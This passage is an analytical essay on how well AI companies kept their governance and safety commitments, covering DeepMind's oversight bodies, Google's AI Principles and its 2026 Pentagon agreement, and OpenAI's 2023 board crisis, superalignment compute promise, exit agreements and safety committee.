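DeepMind's founders asked for the strongest safeguard, a new legal structure, when they had the least bargaining power. In January 2014 they could have refused to sell to Google, but they settled for a board with secret members and a promise about military use. By the time they sought the new structure, Google owned the shares, was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted a return on its money. The founders could still have resigned, but they would have left their research, their colleagues and whatever influence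 they had with Google. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, they had accepted a promise of good conduct in 2014, when they might have obtained a transfer of power.

Turner reports that Hassabis instead came to doubt governance boards, because a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and to prefer mutual trust and a direct role in decisions. His doubt is reasonable, since directors can be timid or badly informed. Turner replies that an executive makes the same hard decisions with less transparency and worse incentives, including company shares and friendships with colleagues. If Hassabis's approach worked, we would expect it to affect Google's decisions on military contracts, about which he had once asked for a promise.

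### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind also set up more open oversight for its health unit. In February 2016 it launched the unit, best known for Streams, an app for doctors and nurses, and appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) lists nine members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the members had full access to the unit's work and that DeepMind had picked people who "could be angry and critical".

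The panel's published reports made it far more visible than the ethics board. In June 2018, King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, called the panel an innovative approach for a technology company and said its challenges had made DeepMind Health better. Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team would join Google. They expected the move, and health executive David Feinberg's arrival at Google, to bring the app to many more patients.

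DeepMind then confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports its reason, that a panel so focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international business. That may have been sincere, but it supports adding members more than ending the reviews. The panel had also become inconvenient. It had urged DeepMind to be clearer about how the health unit would make money, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. In April 2019, when Google was reportedly disbanding the panel, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* mentioned that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. Those complaints do not fit well with the claim of full access.

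The same reorganisation had much less effect on the demands of Britain's data protection regulator, which had audited the handling of patient records. Silicon UK reports that the regulator expected the measures from its audits to stay in place under Google. DeepMind could abolish the panel it had created but had no such power over the regulator.

### Project Maven and the Principles of 2018

By then Google's own staff had forced a larger change. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. Press reports at the time put the initial contract at about 9 million dollars, with much more work possible later. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. The Fortune reporter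 Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management at first refused, several employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract as the revolt grew.

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which included a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". Turner quotes the two most contested entries, which ruled out AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to help directly in injuring them, and AI for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. The remaining entries covered technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

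The Principles gave the staff less than they had asked for. Google remained free to do other work for the military, and the phrase "principal purpose" left room for argument about Maven itself, since software that analyses footage is arguably not a weapon. Within months, however, Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth up to 10 billion dollars, a decision that Turner credits to the Principles. Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so the Principles may not have been the only reason. The withdrawal is still the best evidence that they were more than publicity.

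In the same year, DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They promised not to take part in building, selling or using such weapons, or to support anyone else who did. The pledge was stricter than the Principles but just as easy to abandon.

### The council that lasted a week

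Google still had no outside body to judge whether it was following the Principles. In the spring of 2019 it announced one, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* describes it as an attempt to avoid another backlash like the one over Maven. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year, according to Piper (2019), *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. It would discuss topics including military work, unequal results from algorithms and the use of AI by authoritarian states.

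Google cancelled the council after just over a week. Thousands of employees had petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) records that the appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial.

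The staff had won a second time, but the Principles now had no outside reviewer. The loss was probably small, because a council that met four times a year to give advice could not have blocked a contract. Google could have appointed different members but ended the project instead. Ben Wagner, an academic quoted by The Verge that month, said that most corporate ethics principles were non-binding and had no institutions behind them, so a company could easily praise them and carry on as before.

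### Removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges

On 4 February 2025 Google announced a new version of the Principles in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The new version omitted the section on applications Google would not pursue, which had contained the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Google had adopted those pledges only after a staff revolt, but it could remove them by editing a web page.

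The stated reason was international competition. The post argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. Hassabis made the same case to staff at a meeting in January 2026, telling them it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". At that meeting, which Claw Times describes from a recording, the DeepMind executive Tom Lue said the company now judged defence work by whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks.

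Turner's main objection is that such a test is not a principle, because nobody can violate a commitment to decide each case as it comes up. The 2018 list named uses that Google would refuse even if the benefits looked large. In an interview after the change, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies in Transformer (2026) that this cannot be true of a document that has lost two prohibitions. Turner also rejects the argument from competition, because even if democracies need military AI, a company can supply it for some uses, such as missile defence, and refuse others.

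Google's argument has some merit. When it wrote a rule about drone footage in 2018, it could not anticipate general-purpose models that the same customer might use for cybersecurity, logistics and targeting. A case-by-case review can handle these different uses, provided the reviewers know what the customer intends.

### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

The revised policy soon faced a larger test than Maven when, on 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

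At Google, Turner tried to have an alternative ready. He collected about 250 researchers' signatures on a petition to Dean, and in his own time he wrote a 25-page framework that included contract language and a seven-member review body. Google Cloud, the division that sells to the military, would hold two seats. The body could only advise, and could delay a contract by no more than ten days. If management overruled it, that would be disclosed in a yearly report to all AI employees. Management could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing its unresolved findings.

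Experts in military and surveillance law gave Turner favourable comments on the proposal. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who had not evaluated it by the time Google signed. According to Kingdon's theory, major change requires a finished proposal, but in this case having one was not enough. No sponsor was prepared to leave if the proposal was not adopted.

The Maven protest still had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract under staff pressure in 2018. They worried that it might drop another, especially after Google researchers, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

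On Monday 27 April, hundreds of employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), by amending an existing contract. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counted more than 560 signatures on the letter, and the total later reached about a thousand. On 1 May the government named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

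The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", but says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. He thought OpenAI's contract looked somewhat stronger, though OpenAI had published less of its text.

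Google's internal review can still have an effect. Turner acknowledges that it apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, but the purpose of that contract was obvious from the start. Under an agreement that allows any lawful use, the customer need not tell Google about each one, so the reviewers cannot weigh the benefits and risks of uses they don't know about. DeepMind builds the Gemini models covered by the agreement, so it is very hard to see how the 2014 promise still holds.

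Resignations continued through the year. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director left over the contracts in June. In August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left to start a company. Dean had signed the 2018 weapons pledge, but Turner notes that no public information ties his departure to the Pentagon agreement. The memos quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) announce no new safety rules. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis and reports to Pichai, wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that he wanted to move with "intention and velocity".

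In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. She said in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) that she could not stay at a company that would help to kill people. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified work and that the company knew little about how the Pentagon used its models, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report. Google, which had also signed the White House accord of September 2026, replied in the same article that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely. Liguori disagreed and said colleagues feared retaliation.

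### Why the staff lost their leverage

In 2018 Google's engineers were expensive to replace and could organise quickly, and the contract they opposed was small. All three conditions had changed by 2026. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some of them. She also said that Google had learnt from the protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to find one another. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know of the Pentagon agreement or the letter, because management had never clearly told them about the negotiations.

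Refusing had also become riskier for Google. Leaving Maven in 2018 meant giving up revenue, but in 2026 the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing, and OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms. Even a staff as powerful as in 2018 might have lost, so the weakness of the protest explains only part of the result.

The staff still had some power. Fortune (2026) described one of the most damaging series of departures in DeepMind's history and listed the fight over defence contracts among the causes of discontent. According to company sources cited by Axios, a new Gemini model was months late partly because of low morale. But when researchers leave one at a time after a decision, the damage comes too late to change the contract. Turner had concluded early on that a hundred resignations by ordinary engineers would matter less to Google than a credible threat to resign from about ten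 people it could hardly replace. He found no sign that any of them had made such a threat.

### The five questions

| Question | Terms of the DeepMind sale | AI Principles after Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | The founders in theory; after the sale they worked for Google | Nobody outside Google; staff could only protest or resign |
| Who can change it? | In practice Google, which refused an independent structure in 2021 | Google's management alone, as it did in 2025 |
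| Can outsiders see whether Google keeps it? | No; the ethics board's members and meetings were secret | In part; the text was public, but classified uses are hidden even from most of Google |
| What does a breach cost? | The possible loss of founders and researchers | Resignations and bad press, which did not stop the change |
| Has it held when keeping it was costly? | No public record for the board; the military promise gave way by 2026 | Probably in 2018, when Google dropped a large bid; not in 2025 or 2026 |

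On this evidence the ethics board was cosmetic, although it was secret and may have done work that outsiders don't know about. The Principles are harder to classify. They probably helped Google decide against a contract worth up to 10 billion dollars, which a cosmetic commitment would not have done, and they remained in place for more than six years. But they were never binding, because management could delete them with few consequences once it wanted to do the work they ruled out.

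The protesters of 2018 asked for a policy and got one, at a time when management badly needed their cooperation. They might have obtained something more durable, such as a review body with a duty to report to staff, which would have been harder to remove without anyone noticing. Turner proposed a body like this eight years later, but by then Google no longer needed the staff's agreement to sign.

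## OpenAI: the firing and return of Sam Altman, and the safety departures that followed

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a board that could act independently of management, which DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's consent. They dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

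### What the board could do

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for computing power. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" in its announcement of Altman's dismissal. Most of the directors worked outside the company and held no shares in it. Their duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so in principle they could accept losses that an ordinary company's shareholders would not tolerate. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

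The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

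Those departures made Altman's removal feasible. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered it for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had not thought it feasible and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". No accident or public scandal was involved. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

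### Five days in November

On 16 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document firing Altman and making chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

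Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He later testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors. He also testified that he feared OpenAI's staff would leave en masse, Courthouse News reports in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday his lawyers were preparing the paperwork for a new company to employ them.

Altman testified that the morning after the directors fired him, they asked him to come back. That weekend they also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

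On Sunday the board repeated that it stood by its decision and replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at the company. On Monday 700 employees threatened to follow them, according to Fortune (2023), and the number of signatures later passed 750. In their letter, the employees demanded that every director resign. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to remove Altman. On Tuesday he voted for Altman's return. *Musk v Altman day 9* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had feared the firing would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

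### How staff, Microsoft and a share sale reversed the decision

The directors remained legally entitled to keep Altman out, but they gave way because most of what made OpenAI valuable could leave with its employees. Employees often threaten to quit but rarely do so together, since each of them risks ending up without a job. Microsoft's offer removed that risk. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" and made the threat much more credible, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that ran it, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work.

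Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). After Altman returned, the sale was back on track and the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). Spread evenly over 750 signatories, that would be about $1.3 million each. Holdings were far from even and other shareholders could sell too, so the figure indicates only the scale of the incentive and doesn't prove that money decided the matter. Sutskever, who held $4 billion of vested shares, testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit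 against OpenAI*).

The directors' mistakes made the reversal easier. They gave staff no reason for removing a popular leader, and they had not secured the support of Murati, the executive they named to replace him. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Toner testified that Murati then waited to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever had expected staff not to feel strongly either way. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

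A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff, but it would still have faced Microsoft's offer and the share sale. It also had a commitment problem, because firing a chief executive it distrusted could destroy the organisation it was supposed to protect. When executives said that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission, which was a defensible position for a director of a nonprofit with that purpose. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not agree that week. Once the directors hesitated to accept a collapse, their legal power gave them little leverage. In a 2024 podcast clip described in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it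 didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

### Disagreement about the reasons

Most of the sworn testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder and now a competitor, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle who was right about the firing. Nearly every witness to the firing had a reputation or a financial interest to protect.

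Toner testified that there was no single cause for the firing. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. In an earlier interview covered by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever began his memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

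Altman denied deceiving the board and spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also doubted that the announcement had given the full reason for his dismissal, Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports. Parts of Sutskever's testimony favor Altman. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner, as a director, to publish her paper, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave. He had not checked the memo's claims with several of the people it named, and said it had not occurred to him to do so.

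It is harder to say whether the directors acted over safety. Fortune (2023) reports that Toner told the Wall Street Journal the firing was about trust, not AI safety. Yet some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety procedures. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, but he heard about it only from Murati, so the memo does not independently confirm her account. He also admitted that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

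Trust and safety are hard to separate for a board like this one, whose part-time directors learn what the company is testing mainly from its executives. If they can't rely on the chief executive's account, they can't oversee safety, even if they have no complaint about any particular product.

### The new board and the WilmerHale review

The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July. Neither Altman nor Brockman was on the board at first, and OpenAI promised an independent review of the events. The outgoing directors had thus kept Altman somewhat separate from the people who would judge his conduct.

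But Altman and Microsoft had a say in choosing those people. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to some candidates and approved others. He said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". According to GeekWire, he opposed Diane Greene, formerly of Google's cloud business, and the investor Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He defended his role by saying that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The outgoing directors formally appointed their successors, but by then they had little bargaining power left.

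Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the directors had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The directors had acted within their broad discretion but hurriedly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

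The summary is more favourable to the old board than its use suggested. WilmerHale also concluded that the November announcement, which questioned Altman's candour, had accurately recounted the directors' decision and reasons. It found that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him, but did not find their complaints false. The full report would help to settle the matter, but OpenAI did not publish it (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). Both members of the committee that oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

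On the day it released the summary, the board returned Altman to his board seat and added three directors. Nadella had suggested one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. The board also adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, and new committees, including one on mission and strategy. These are sensible measures for any large company, but none of them set a condition for releasing a model or gave anyone outside the company power over it.

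One reason, on Kingdon's theory, is that nobody appears to have had a finished safety rule to insert into the deal. The November negotiations were over lists of directors. The old board had spent its effort deciding whether to remove Altman, and its opponents wanted stability and had board candidates ready.

### The Preparedness Framework came from earlier work

Soon after the crisis, on 18 December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of the Preparedness Framework, its first safety framework. It covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models that act autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each area. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing a model if any rating remained critical. Management made the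 decisions, but the board could reverse them.

The crisis does not appear to have prompted the framework. OpenAI announced the team behind it, and plans for a policy of this kind, in October 2023, before that month's arguments about the board became public. Governments were also asking for such policies ahead of Britain's AI safety summit in early November. The upheaval may have influenced the final wording, particularly the board's right to reverse management's decisions, but no earlier draft is public to confirm this.

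The framework soon came under commercial pressure. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before its launch in May, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company did carry out the tests, so the framework had some effect on practice, but the launch date seems to have determined how long they took.

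### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", to be used over those four years.

The wording allowed for much less than a fifth of the company's computing, though many people took it to mean a fifth. In a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and then used 2,000 over the next four years, it would owe the team 20 units, or 1% of what it used. OpenAI never published how much computing it had secured, a yearly schedule or an account of what it delivered.

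Even on the narrow reading, the team seems not to have received its share. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune reporter Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, and the loose wording makes the shortfall hard to measure. But Leike confirmed part of their account under his own name, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

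Both leaders had left by then. Sutskever had lost his board seat in November, which left the promise without its strongest supporter among the directors. He announced his departure from the company on 14 May 2024 and later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, so he may not have left in protest. Leike resigned in protest the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do.

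OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups. John Schulman, a cofounder who took charge of alignment research, left for Anthropic in August, as Leike had done in May. In court, Sutskever described the team's research as the most important work for the long term.

OpenAI never formally withdrew the promise. After five US senators asked about it in July 2024, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original promise was to one team working on one research problem. Under the new version, OpenAI could count testing products and filtering harmful outputs, much of which it had to do anyway to sell its products. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, because OpenAI kept the 20% figure but changed what it meant.

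### The exit agreements

Unlike Leike, many former employees believed they could not criticise OpenAI in public. On 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his criticism, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

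Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign. He expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he was free to talk to reporters on the record.

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Four days later Piper published company documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed papers that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' shares or keep them out of share sales, though he may not have read the papers closely. In at least two cases, the company had given departing employees seven days to accept the terms.

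On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. It also dropped those terms from its standard exit papers.

Some of the people this released wanted broader protections. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They also asked companies to support open criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that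 ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

OpenAI replied that it already had a hotline and agreed that debate was important, but it did not adopt the letter's principles as binding rules. AI whistleblowers gained legal protection only later, through legislation. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the old agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to officials. The complaint made it legally risky for OpenAI to reinstate such terms.

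### Why the exit terms changed and the computing promise did not hold

Both problems became public at OpenAI in the same week, under the same chief executive. The company resolved one in six days, and two and a half months later it redefined the other, so the amount of attention cannot explain the difference.

OpenAI had less to lose by giving up its power to cancel shares than by giving computing power to the superalignment team, which explains much of the difference in how it handled the two. By Altman's account, OpenAI had never used its power to cancel shares, so it lost no money by giving that power up. Keeping it would have been a problem with staff and recruits, because every employee held equity or hoped to, and every recruit could now ask whether the shares in a job offer were really theirs. Computing power was the company's scarcest resource, and whatever the superalignment team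 used was unavailable for training or running products that competed with Google.

The clauses were also easier to verify than the computing promise. Piper could publish them, and any former employee could compare them with their own papers. Altman could not plausibly dispute their meaning. To check the computing promise, an outsider would have needed internal records and a definition of 20% that OpenAI had never given. Anonymous sources could report that the team had received less than it was promised, and the company could respond by calculating the share differently.

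The promises also benefited groups with different amounts of power. The exit terms affected everyone who worked at OpenAI, including staff who cared little about long-term safety, and that workforce had shown in November that it could act together. The superalignment team was small. Its leaders' main leverage was the threat to resign, and they had already resigned by the time the public learned of the shortfall. Their resignations embarrassed the company but, as at Google, came after the decision and did not change it.

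OpenAI could not easily take back its written release of former employees, because each of them could rely on it in court. No one had such a right under the computing promise.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In the same two weeks, on 28 May 2024, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive who had joined the board in March. Five senior OpenAI staff also took part. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

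The committee's timing suggests a response to the departures, though the March reforms had already mentioned new committees, and OpenAI announced in the same post that it had begun training its next major model. The committee's obvious weakness was that Altman was a member. He would help decide whether the safeguards on his own products were adequate, then receive the recommendations as a director and carry them out as chief executive.

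Two days earlier, Toner and McCauley had argued in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments needed to regulate AI companies. McCauley testified in a deposition, reported by Piedmont Exedra, that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had found no safety concern behind the firing. This was accurate, but it didn't address the argument that a board can have full legal authority over a company and still lose to the people who finance it.

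On 16 September OpenAI published the results of the review. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who had joined the board in August, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined them. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until it was satisfied.

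This was the first safeguard from the episode that addressed releases directly and let people outside management decide on them. A reformer might have wanted such a clause in November, but it came ten months later and through a separate process. The board could still replace the committee's members or abolish it, because the committee had no legal standing until two state attorneys general set conditions in 2025. Kolter and his colleagues also relied on information from management, which the old board had said it could not trust.

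### The five questions

| Question | Board's power to dismiss the chief executive | 20% of computing power | Release from the exit terms | Safety and Security Committee, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | A majority of the directors | Nobody | Each former employee, in court | The committee, with the full board |
| Who can change it? | The board; in practice staff and Microsoft reversed its use | Management, which broadened it in 2024 | OpenAI cannot reclaim rights it has waived, but can write new terms for new staff | The board |
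| Can outsiders see whether OpenAI keeps it? | Yes | No; OpenAI published no baseline or figures | Mostly; former staff have the papers and can talk | In part; OpenAI chose what to publish |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing for failing to use the power; using it nearly cost the company its staff | Departures and bad press | Lawsuits, recruiting trouble and a regulator's attention | Embarrassment, and possibly resignations |
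| Has it held when keeping it was costly? | No | No, according to former staff | Little sign of a costly test | No public test by September 2024 |

The computing promise comes closest to the definition of a cosmetic commitment. It may have had some effect in its first months, since the team published research, but it did not hold when computing became scarce. The release from the exit terms was the easiest of these commitments to keep, but it bound OpenAI within its scope and made later criticism by former employees possible.

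The board's power of dismissal doesn't fit either label well. The directors had a real legal power and used it, but they failed because the people they needed were free to leave, had somewhere to go and stood to lose money if they stayed. The new committee had a narrower power, which may make it easier to use. Delaying a model by a month would lose OpenAI revenue, but it would probably not lead hundreds of employees to move to Microsoft.

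## OpenAI: the conversion of 2025 and the conditions set by two attorneys general

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and was free to abolish it until October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more ordinary company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could go to court to stop it. That October, they agreed not to object in return for written terms, several of which concern safety.

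### Why OpenAI could not restructure freely

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must manage its assets for a stated purpose. They may not sell those assets cheaply or use them for private profit. The intended beneficiaries are usually too numerous to enforce these duties themselves, so the law gives that role to a public official. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

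California had a separate claim. Its attorney general supervises charitable assets held by out-of-state nonprofits that do business or have assets in California, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

OpenAI therefore wanted a formal assurance from both officials that they would not object. It also had a deadline, because half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. A state lawsuit lasting years could have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if it eventually won.

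Microsoft also had to agree to the conversion, and it used that leverage for commercial ends. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. Of the parties that could hold up the deal, only the attorneys general had a legal duty to bargain for the public.

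### The plan of December 2024 and the reversal of May 2025

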